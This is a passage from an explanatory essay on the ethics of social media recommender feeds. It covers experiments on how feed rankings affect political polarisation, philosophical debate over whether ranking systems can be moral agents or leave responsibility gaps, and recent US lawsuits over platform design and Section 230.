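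Giving newcomers a fair opportunity needn't burden viewers much. Suppose 10,000 newcomers each upload a video every day, and the system has to show each video 200 times to judge its appeal. That takes two million views a day, or two for each of a million viewers. Deciding what to measure in those views is harder. If the system measures only engagement, the kitchen video will pass easily.

Lazar leaves open how to balance the interests of speakers and audiences, so the theory can't produce a ranking by itself. It does give reasons against two popular ways of ranking posts. Giving users whatever they want relies on preferences that the platform has helped form. Showing posts in date order avoids judging their merits, which Lazar counts as an advantage. But it leaves users to do the filtering and gives up the chance to direct public attention to things that matter.

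### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Researchers have run several large experiments on one possible harm to the public, political hostility. They usually measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

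Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on experiments that each lasted about three months. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) gave some consenting users a feed in date order. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge didn't change significantly.

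Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that people become polarised because they mostly hear from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the treatment group's feeds. The share of such posts fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. This had no measurable effect on affective polarisation or on seven other measures of political attitudes. The posts that replaced them came mostly from sources that leaned neither way, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of hearing less from one's own side than about the effect of hearing more from the other.

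In another of these experiments, about 23,000 people used Facebook without any reshared posts, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). Removing these posts didn't detectably affect their opinions either.

These results are evidence against the claim that a few months of Facebook's ranking makes people much more hostile, but they don't rule out a small effect. Nyhan and colleagues say they can exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could easily have missed one of 0.03.

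The date-order experiment also took place during an unusual period. According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique of the experiment, Facebook's temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. The comparison may therefore have made Facebook's usual ranking look better at limiting misinformation than it was. This affects the findings about what people saw more directly than those about how hostile they felt.

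### Two experiments on X

The Meta experiments changed the order of posts or the sources they came from. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed how much hostile content people saw, whichever side it came from. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users for ten days before the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent posts to a language model, which identified those expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and up others', and left the control groups' feeds in their usual order.

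People who saw fewer hostile posts felt more than 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American polarisation. Effects on negative emotions appeared while people were using the feed but not in the survey afterwards.

The experiment shows that ranking can affect political hostility, but not that the effect lasts. It also raises an ethical question, because the researchers deliberately showed some people more hostile posts. Nyhan and colleagues had chosen only to reduce like-minded content, partly to avoid such concerns.

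In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty, but switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right. The table shows the results for people who started on the chronological feed.

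| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Moved to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican policy priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off didn't move these opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. So an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, like Guess and colleagues', may miss influence that has already happened.

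The evidence for the rightward shift comes from about 1,200 people, and the plausible range for the first row is from less than 1 percentage point to almost 9. These people had also been using the feed that most users didn't use, so they may respond differently from most users. Still, measuring only polarisation would have shown no effect and missed a change in what people thought.

### Ranking for agreement across political divides

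Researchers have proposed bridging, which favours posts likely to appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 60% of left-wing users and 4% of right-wing users would like one post, while 25% of each group would like another. If the groups are equal in size, a ranking by likes puts the divisive post first, by 32% to 25%. A bridging system could instead score each post by the percentage of likes in the group that likes it less, which would put the second post first, by 25% to 4%.

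The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an online experiment with American liberals and conservatives. 500 people voted on 72 short posts. Then another 1,000 stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Feeds of posts popular with the reader's own side led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other feed, yet readers rated those posts as more insightful. Bridging increased agreement in some cases, but both sides can agree on something false. A separate ranking designed for accuracy made people's factual judgements more accurate.

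The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment that found no effect on well-being, tested rankings of this kind on real feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives:

- Uprank Bridging favoured posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
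- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes, for example by showing liberals taking a conservative position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

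Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it grows in the United States in an average two and a half years. People felt warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Add News and the version that moved toxic posts down had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations.

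Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, so a calmer ranking doesn't always reduce use. People's reported experiences on social media worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of good and bad experiences. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline, perhaps because they inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

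All five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely. But the combined result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. A platform that adopted these rankings might see larger effects, because it could also change feeds on phones, which the extension couldn't.

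### May a platform reduce hostility without asking?

The people in Stray's experiment had agreed to take part, but a platform that adopted one of these rankings would apply it to people who came for other things, such as football scores, and never asked to feel warmer towards their political opponents.

Nobody asked for engagement ranking either, and the results from X suggest that a platform's ordinary ranking can change political opinions. A platform has to choose some order, but that doesn't make every political aim acceptable. Customers could object if a newsagent arranged his rack to change how they vote.

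The best case for reducing hostility rests on harm to other people. Someone may enjoy posts that insult the other side, but the people insulted bear some of the harm, so the user's enjoyment doesn't settle whether the system should promote such posts. This argument doesn't need the user's consent, but it does need evidence of harm, and that evidence is weaker than it looks. Stray and colleagues note that some scholars find little connection between affective polarisation and support for political violence or undemocratic norms, and their own rankings reduced affective polarisation without affecting support for violence.

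Coldness towards a party can also be justified. People who dislike a party because it tries to stop its opponents from voting haven't made a mistake that a feed should correct. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it or enforce agreement.

The way a platform reduces hostility therefore matters. Moving threats and insults down the feed changes how people argue, and the platform can publish the rule and apply it to every side. Rewarding a system for better thermometer scores would instead make users' feelings its objective, and the system could then raise its score by hiding true reports of what a party had done. The same method could make people warmer towards whichever party the owner preferred.

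### Who may decide?

Lazar doubts that users' consent gives a platform the authority to decide. Someone who accepts the terms of service can't consent for people who never joined but are affected by the platform's decisions. Letting each user choose a ranking has a similar weakness. If calmer politics benefits everyone, each person can enjoy it while keeping an angry feed, so too few people may choose a calmer feed.

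Governments can claim to act for the public, but the public also needs to be able to criticise them. An official who could order platforms to reduce hostility might decide that criticism of the government was hostile. In the United States, the constitution is also an obstacle. *First Amendment Governance* recounts how platforms argued in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case, that state laws dictating their moderation policies violated their freedom of expression.

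Lazar would prefer democratic governments to set broad aims and stay out of daily decisions. Publicly funded but independent platforms, modelled on the BBC, could pursue those aims, or private companies could do so under rules that make engagement and surveillance less profitable. Until then, Lazar allows that companies may act because nobody else can, provided they aim at communicative justice and support proper regulation. That permission is easy to abuse, since most companies would claim to meet those conditions. Their claim would be more credible if they published their rules in advance and let outsiders audit the effects, both of which Lazar recommends.

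### Do tiny effects matter across a population?

A fall in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations would move the median person to about the 49th percentile, a change nobody would notice in a friend. But small shifts can affect many people at the extremes. If polarisation follows a bell curve and everyone shifts equally, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average falls from 2.28% to 2.13%. Nyhan and colleagues report that 231 million people used Facebook each month in the United States in late 2020, so about 330,000 fewer of them would be above that threshold.

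The calculation assumes that the angriest people respond as much as everyone else, which the combined result can't show. It also assumes that crossing a threshold on an index matters. The figure would mean more if, for example, people above the threshold were known to threaten their neighbours.

Lazar explains how contributions that seem harmless can add up to harm. In one case, a thousand people each press a button that has a one in a thousand chance of drowning a man. Each press is unlikely to kill him, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. In another case, each press adds a litre of water to the man's tank, and he drowns once it holds more than 700 litres, so no press could kill him alone. Lazar thinks posts can work in both ways, as when a thousand mild jokes about one person become unbearable together. Banning each joker would be disproportionate, but the platform is responsible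 for bringing the jokes together and can show them to fewer people.

So a small effect on each person may still matter when many people are affected. But anyone who multiplies the benefits of a ranking by the number of people affected has to multiply its harms too. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people's reported experiences worsened slightly more, in standard deviations, than their polarisation fell. Across 231 million people, a great many would have a slightly worse experience in exchange for a reduction in hostility whose practical benefits nobody has yet measured.

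## Can the system itself be responsible, or only the people behind it?

A recommender system, not an employee, picked the videos about loneliness that fill the late-night viewer's feed. If they make her life worse and she asks who is to blame, everyone involved can point to somebody else. The engineers can say that they built a system that learns, the executives that they never saw her feed, and the creators that they only uploaded videos. She may then blame the system itself. Some philosophers think that software can be a moral agent, meaning something that can do right or wrong. Others think that calling it one would help the people behind it escape blame.

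### A moral agent without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a program can be a moral agent even if it has no mind. They begin with three conditions for being an agent of any kind:

- Interactivity: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without anything outside prompting the change.
- Adaptability: experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

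Whether something meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer considers, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. One of their examples is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the colours of the beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a defeat, he leaves out the beads he drew. After a win, he replaces each with four of the same colour. If a box starts with four beads for each of three moves, each move has a 33% chance of being chosen. One defeat lowers the chance of repeating the losing move to 27%, while one win raises the chance of repeating the winning move to 47%.

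Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make its own moves, but doesn't see it learn. Over a tournament it improves, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who opens the boxes finds that the rule for adding and removing beads never changes, so at that level Menace doesn't adapt and isn't an agent.

A moral agent must also be able to cause good or evil. Floridi and Sanders imagine two hospital carers, H and W, who both respond to a patient's condition, vary the treatment and learn from the results. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is a human and the other is a program, but an observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent should count the program too.

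Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for an evil if it is the source of it, but responsible only if it also had the right mental states, such as knowing what it was doing. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was accountable but not responsible. The same is true of a program that causes harm, and Floridi and Sanders agree that blaming it would be ridiculous.

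They do think a program can be good or bad, depending on whether it stays within a limit. For a spam filter, the limit might be the percentage of emails it sorts wrongly. For a feed, it might be the percentage of sessions that users regret the next morning. But people have to set the limit, so this method can only check a system against a moral standard they have already chosen.

### How a recommender fits the conditions

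Burr and colleagues match the conditions to a recommender as follows.

| Condition | How a recommender meets it |
|---|---|
| Interactivity | It monitors users and collects data about them |
| Autonomy | It selects actions that maximise its utility |
| Adaptability | It uses relevance feedback to update its model |
| Able to cause good or evil | Its decisions have effects that people can judge morally |

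They say that recommenders meet all of them, but they stay neutral on whether this makes a recommender a moral agent.

Autonomy is the criterion that recommender systems fit least well. A feed usually picks videos in response to somebody opening the app. A system that also retrains itself overnight fits the definition better. But a program can be autonomous in this sense without any plans or values, so this autonomy is much less than the self-government that the late-night viewer might lose.

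Another problem is that whether the feed counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction. A viewer sees the feed adapt, while an engineer reading the training code sees it follow a fixed rule for updating numbers, much like Menace. If X's feed was an agent while its code was secret, it would be odd if publishing the code stopped it from being one. Floridi and Sanders can reply that the right level depends on the purpose, and that most users never see the code. But then calling the feed an agent mainly describes what users can observe, which is a poor basis for deciding who is responsible for it.

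### Repair, removal and deletion

People censure each other in ways that range from disapproval to prison and execution. Floridi and Sanders propose equivalents for programs: repairing them, moving them to where they can't affect anybody, and deleting them without a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar options for an infected file.

A company could repair the late-night viewer's feed by giving dwell time less weight after midnight. It could also take the system out of the app and test it on old data, or delete the model. Deletion is the most severe of these penalties, but if the company then trained a new model on the same logs with the same objective, the new model would probably learn to show her the same videos.

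None of these measures punishes the system. Floridi and Sanders compare them to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, says that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because nobody can punish a thing that feels and values nothing.

Repairing a feed also depends on people, who have to notice the problem, decide that it is worth fixing and pay for the work. Burr and colleagues suggest that when a system restricts someone's autonomy, the system or its designers should face some form of censure. The choice between them matters because a reprimand may give designers a reason to act differently next time, whereas adjusting the software may burden them very little.

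### Does a moral agent have to understand what it does?

Burr and colleagues point out that many animals would meet the three conditions, though people don't normally regard them as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders accept this. A rescue dog that finds someone under rubble is the source of a good act, even if the dog thinks it is playing a game.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, agrees that dogs are agents but says that only people can deliberate about reasons. Himma defines a moral agent as one whose behaviour is governed by moral standards. Such an agent must be able to choose freely and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic principles such as not harming people without good cause, and seeing which facts make a principle relevant. A model that predicts dwell time can do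 none of this. It may predict that a fortieth video will hold a viewer's attention, but it can't recognise her tiredness as a reason to stop.

Himma also thinks it reasonable to suppose that these abilities require consciousness. Praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Véliz defends a similar view by imagining moral zombies, creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it has never felt pain. Véliz thinks that acting for a moral reason involves caring about something, and that a being without feelings can't care.

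One of Véliz's examples, which is close to a recommender, is software that finds people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, so that expensive, low-quality colleges can advertise to them. The software can neither question whether it is right to prey on these people nor resign.

Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. This is truer of ranking models than of today's language models, which often change their answers when a user gives them a reason. Véliz could reply that a language model still feels nothing. The argument would then depend entirely on feeling, and it is not obvious that a being which understood a reason and acted on it would also need to have felt pain to be responsible. We needn't settle this for an ordinary feed, because it lacks understanding as well as feeling.

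Floridi and Sanders reply that these objections confuse where an act came from with whether its source deserves praise or blame. Parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong long before they hold her responsible for it. Véliz answers that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as open to praise and blame. Hurricanes also cause harm, but nobody calls them agents. The example of the child is also weaker than it looks, because parents correct her partly so that she will come to see why hitting is wrong, while an engineer who lowers one of a feed's weights does not hope that the feed will understand why.

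Much of this disagreement is about a word, since both sides accept that software can cause harm and that it doesn't deserve blame. In practice, they disagree about the effects of using the word. Floridi and Sanders want people to stop insisting on finding a guilty human being. Véliz fears that designers will escape blame and become reckless. For feeds, Véliz's worry seems more serious, because the companies are easy to identify and have a lot to gain from blaming the system.

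### Whose intentions does a feed carry?

Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) takes a position between the two. On the traditional account, an action is an outward event that is caused by someone's mental states, including an intention to act, and that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson accepts that computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. But unlike rivers and hurricanes, computer systems are made by people for a purpose. Johnson therefore calls them "moral entities" but not moral agents, and says that the designer, the system and the user act together.

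Johnson gives the example of a child who steps on a landmine years after a battle. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the intentions of the designers and soldiers explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson says human intentions also explain what a learning program does, because it learns in the way people programmed it to.

Landmines do what their designers want, whereas nobody wanted the feed to find lonely people. But the company did want it to find whatever kept people watching, so it still shares responsibility. A manager who tells his sales staff to sell by any method that works is likewise partly responsible for methods he never thought of.

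The soldiers used the mine, and the child only set it off. It is less clear who counts as the user of a feed. The late-night viewer opens the app for her own purposes, as a user does, but the company deployed the system and chose its objective.

### Judging a decision without a culprit

We can judge what a feed shows without deciding whether the feed is a moral agent. Brey (2014) uses the term "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications, including people, animals and artefacts. A bus timetable that strands night workers is bad if the company could have run a better one. Likewise, a fortieth video about loneliness is a bad recommendation if it harms the viewer and the system had better options. Burr and colleagues say that these systems' decisions are morally significant whether or not the systems are moral agents.

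Judging a recommendation is different from judging a person. A bad recommendation is a reason to change the system, even if everyone involved acted reasonably. Someone can also deserve blame even if the recommendation turned out well, like a negligent doctor whose patient recovers.

### Can it be nobody's fault?

If the system can't be responsible, the natural conclusion is that the people behind it must be. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that in some cases nobody is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

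1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it works, and the manual passes control to the operator by explaining what the machine will do.
3. A machine that goes on learning changes its own rules while in use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the results.

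Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. A man who uses one properly and burns his house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

For the third step, Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise average waiting times, but couldn't have predicted this delay. Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error has to make errors. If it uses a neural network, nobody can inspect it to see what it has learned.

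The company whose system served the late-night viewer could also make this argument. Nobody there could have predicted that she would see forty videos about loneliness in one night. The system had to try things out to learn what she would watch, and its code contained no instruction to look for loneliness.

Johnson's analysis suggests that designers who don't know what their program will do are taking a risk, and that ignorance of the details doesn't excuse them for taking it. Suppose a trial leads a company to expect that a new feed will seriously disturb the sleep of 1% of its million users. The company can't name any of these 10,000 people, but it can foresee that there will be about that many. Burr and colleagues likewise mention that how far a company is accountable could depend on whether a fault was foreseeable before launch.

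Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But he calls that a different point and says that there may have been no safe alternative. A company that runs a feed does have alternatives, such as showing posts in date order, asking users what they want, or stopping autoplay at midnight, even if each has drawbacks.

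What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released a worm, a self-copying program, on the internet when worms were new. It spread much faster than he expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, but nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today. The first engineers to rank posts by engagement may have had a similar excuse, but their successors can no longer use it.

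The company also has more control than Matthias's lift manufacturer. It doesn't choose each video, but it sets the objective and can change it, as X has done repeatedly. Its control is imperfect, since a new weight may have effects that nobody expected. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) examines whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. An ordinary feed is far less autonomous than that, because it updates its predictions but not its objective.

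Finally, the manufacturer might sell the lift and never see it again, while a platform runs its feed every day and records what happens. It is therefore reasonable to expect the platform to look for harm and respond. This duty requires it to notice when failures start to accumulate, not to foresee every one.

### More than one gap

These replies are mostly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the lack of anyone to blame, which was Matthias's concern, the culpability gap, and distinguish it from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. "Accountability" here means something close to being able to explain a decision to other people, whereas for Floridi and Sanders it only means being the source of the result. Active responsibility is forward-looking and concerns whether people know their duties and are able and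 willing to carry them out.

Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. The late-night viewer might establish that the executives were at fault and still find nobody who can tell her why those videos appeared. Or an engineer might explain the ranking to her fully but have no authority to change it.

Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people contributed, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface and a weak response to early reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. It is hard to blame any one person for the deaths, but that doesn't mean nobody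 did wrong.

Some harms may be nobody's fault. Even if a company tested a feed carefully, watched for problems and fixed them quickly, a few people would probably still be worse off. Matthias notes that societies already deal with blameless accidents by sharing the cost through insurance or taxes. A company could also owe help to someone it had harmed through no fault of its own, just as a careful guest who breaks a vase should offer to replace it.

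### The late-night viewer's case, person by person

The late-night viewer's case needs more detail before we can divide the responsibility. Suppose that these are the facts.

| Person | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager, who made viewing time the objective | Some people watch for longer than they want to | The objective, if the executives agreed |
| Engineer, who chose dwell time as a signal | People linger for many reasons | Whether the system uses the signal, and how |
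| Executives | A company survey found that 40% of people who watched after one in the morning regretted it | The objective, the tests and whether to keep running the feed |
| Maker of one of the videos | Sad titles attract viewers | The video and its title |
| The late-night viewer | She would be tired the next day | Whether she opened the app and, with more difficulty, when she stopped |

The executives are the most to blame, because they had the clearest warning and the most power. They had never heard of this viewer, but they knew many people were in her position, and they left the feed as it was. If they had tried a change and were waiting for the results, they would deserve much less blame.

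The product manager knew less, but chose a measure that counts unwanted viewing as a success. Her responsibility depends partly on what happened in the meeting. If she proposed asking users whether their time was well spent, and the executives refused, they bear more of the blame. If nobody raised the question, she can't say the system made the choice for her.

The engineer's case is the most ordinary. According to Burr and colleagues, whether a company uses a signal depends mainly on whether it improves predictions. Dwell time improved them, so by the usual test the engineer did a good job. The engineer's fault, if there was one, was not pointing out that predicting lingering more accurately does not show whether people are glad they lingered. That is a smaller failing than ignoring the survey, though the choice of signal had a large effect on what people saw.

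The video's maker could not have known that the viewer had already watched 39 others like it. He is responsible for what he says in the video and for any false promise in its title, but the company's system put the sequence together. He would deserve more blame if he had tried to keep viewers watching by making them feel hopeless.

Each of them could say that the harm would have happened anyway, because another engineer would have added dwell time and another video would have taken the fortieth place. But if this excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for a harm that several people helped cause. At most, it shows that one person's refusal might not have been enough to protect her.

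### Does the viewer share responsibility because she clicked?

The viewer is part of the cause, because the system learned from her lingering and she could have put her phone in another room. Burr and colleagues say that a system is only partly responsible for changes in someone's behaviour, because human minds have weaknesses that it can exploit.

A user's weakness seems an odd reason to reduce the system's share of responsibility. A pickpocket is no less guilty because his victim was distracted. If a company's system exploits a weakness, that weakness helps explain the harm but doesn't excuse the company.

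The viewer's responsibility depends on what she knew and how free she was to stop. She probably didn't know that pausing over a video would make the system show her more like it, so the company can't treat her pauses as requests. But people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues predicted their own use quite accurately, and a viewer who has stayed up late for twenty nights has good reason to expect another late night. She could set a timer at dinner, when stopping is easier to plan, and it would be condescending to say that she has no part in how her evenings go.

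But this is mostly a responsibility to look after herself. If she has to drive a school bus at seven, she also owes it to the children to be awake. Neither duty gives the company permission to make it harder for her to sleep. A 14-year-old who stayed up watching the same videos would have less responsibility, and the company would have more reason to be careful.

A user's clicks help train the system that serves other people. She isn't to blame for what those people see, because she can't know how the company will use her data and her contribution is tiny. She is more like the child who steps on a mine in Johnson's example than the soldiers who laid it, though unlike the child, she had some idea of what might happen to her.

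More than one person can be fully responsible for the same act. If two men steal a piano together, each is fully guilty of the theft. So even if the viewer was foolish to keep watching, that doesn't reduce the executives' responsibility.

### Can a company that watches everything plead ignorance?

Matthias's argument depends on people not knowing what a machine will do. That is easier to accept when the machine is on Mars, as in another of his examples, than when it sends a record of every pause to the company that runs it. The company serving the late-night viewer records when she watches, for how long and what comes next. Because it monitors her closely enough to predict her fortieth video, it can't claim that it couldn't have known she was awake.

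The company can truthfully say that the log doesn't show whether the videos comforted or upset a late-night viewer. But its ignorance is partly a choice, because it could cheaply ask a sample of these viewers how they feel. If 5,000 randomly chosen late-night viewers answered a question about regret the next day, and 40% said yes, the sampling error would be only about 1.4 percentage points either way. The answers would be less reliable if the unhappiest people ignored the question, but the company would no longer be guessing.

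Data can sit on a server without anyone knowing what it contains. Probably no employee has ever read this viewer's log, and she might be horrified if one did. Looking for harm can itself become intrusive, particularly if the company tries to work out who is depressed. Instead of examining individuals, it can compare groups, ask volunteers, and delete the answers after analysing them.

Blaming companies only for what they know would also give them a reason not to look. A company that surveyed its users and found widespread regret would be more open to blame than one that never asked. It makes more sense to judge both by what they could have found out with reasonable effort. The company that ignored its own survey may still deserve harsher blame, but the other had the same kind of logs and could have run the same survey, so its ignorance does not excuse it and is a further failing.

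## What have courts and regulators held platforms answerable for?

American courts have mostly considered whether platforms are responsible in lawsuits by people who say that a platform injured them. The European Commission has accused companies of failing in a duty to look for risks and reduce them. Both approaches make the company answerable, so nobody has to divide the blame among its engineers and executives.

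### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers by her initials, sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, saying that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), she also sued TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but they settled before the trial for undisclosed sums.

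Her claim was for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and harming somebody as a result. She didn't have to prove that anyone wanted to hurt her. The moral idea is that people who carelessly create a danger should be responsible for the harm it causes, as when a landlord leaves a staircase unlit and a tenant falls. Graff similarly holds that a company can wrong users by exposing them to a predictable risk, whatever it intended.

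On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and warn others. Punitive damages therefore imply that the companies deserve blame as well as owing her money.

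Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It surely is complex, but Instagram could be a substantial factor in a teenager's harm without being the only one, and Meta could still be responsible for its part. It is harder to know whether Instagram made any difference to K.G.M. The jurors had to judge that from the evidence about her life, because they couldn't observe how she would have fared had she never opened the app.

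YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). That would matter if the plaintiff's complaint were mainly about comparing herself with people she knew, but it matters much less for autoplay, which can keep someone watching a stranger's videos as easily as a friend's.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July.

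The case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. Jury selection for the second bellwether trial in Los Angeles began on 28 October. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that two plaintiffs are suing Meta and Snap over features including endless scrolling.

### Why the lawyers talked about autoplay

K.G.M.'s lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than the content she saw. They did this because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. A website therefore usually isn't liable for a libellous comment, although a newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter it prints. The law rests on the moral idea that people should answer for their own words. It also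 has a practical purpose, since website owners would be tempted to delete anything risky if they might have to defend every post in court.

Meta argued that Section 230 defeats the verdict. Its lawyers said K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

This argument is better than it may sound. Few people would stay up scrolling through an endless feed of bus timetables, so the content must matter. But the same videos would probably hold people for less time if they had to look up each one. Since the content and the feed produce the effect together, asking which one caused it makes as little sense as asking whether the gas or the match caused an explosion. Under Section 230, though, a lot of money can depend on the answer.

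The focus on design also limits what we can learn from the verdict about recommender systems. Most of the ethical charges against feeds concern what the ranking chooses, whereas autoplay starts the next video whichever one was chosen. Lawyers who want to avoid arguments about content have good reason to say little about ranking. The jurors condemned how two companies designed their products, but we can't infer that they would have condemned ranking for engagement on its own.

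### Is a recommendation the platform's own act?

Section 230 protects a platform from a lawsuit over the ranking itself if recommending a video is part of publishing somebody else's words, but it may not if the recommendation is the platform's own conduct or speech.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a mother to pursue a case against TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had imitated a dangerous "challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression. They concluded that TikTok's recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The ruling didn't establish that TikTok was to blame for the death.

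One objection is that every site has to put posts in some order, so if any ordering counts as the site's own speech, Section 230 protects very little. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) disagrees with the Third Circuit. A possible compromise is to distinguish between answering a request, as when a child searches for a dangerous video, and making an unrequested suggestion, as when an app shows the video to a child who didn't search for it. But feeds would then get less protection than search engines for showing the same video, and many systems do both.

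Courts have disagreed since *Anderson*. The table gives four later rulings.

| Ruling | View of recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Patterson v. Meta*, New York's intermediate appeals court, July 2025 | Recommending is publishing, which Section 230 covers, and also a protected editorial choice | Claims dismissed |
| Federal trial court in San Jose, August 2026 | The constitution doesn't protect recommending as it protects blocking speech | California's law on "addictive feeds" not suspended |
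| *California v. Meta*, Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Not decided | About 2,400 lawsuits continue |
| *Patterson v. Meta*, New York's highest court, November 2026 | Not decided for Meta, Google and Reddit | Claims dismissed because of weak causation |

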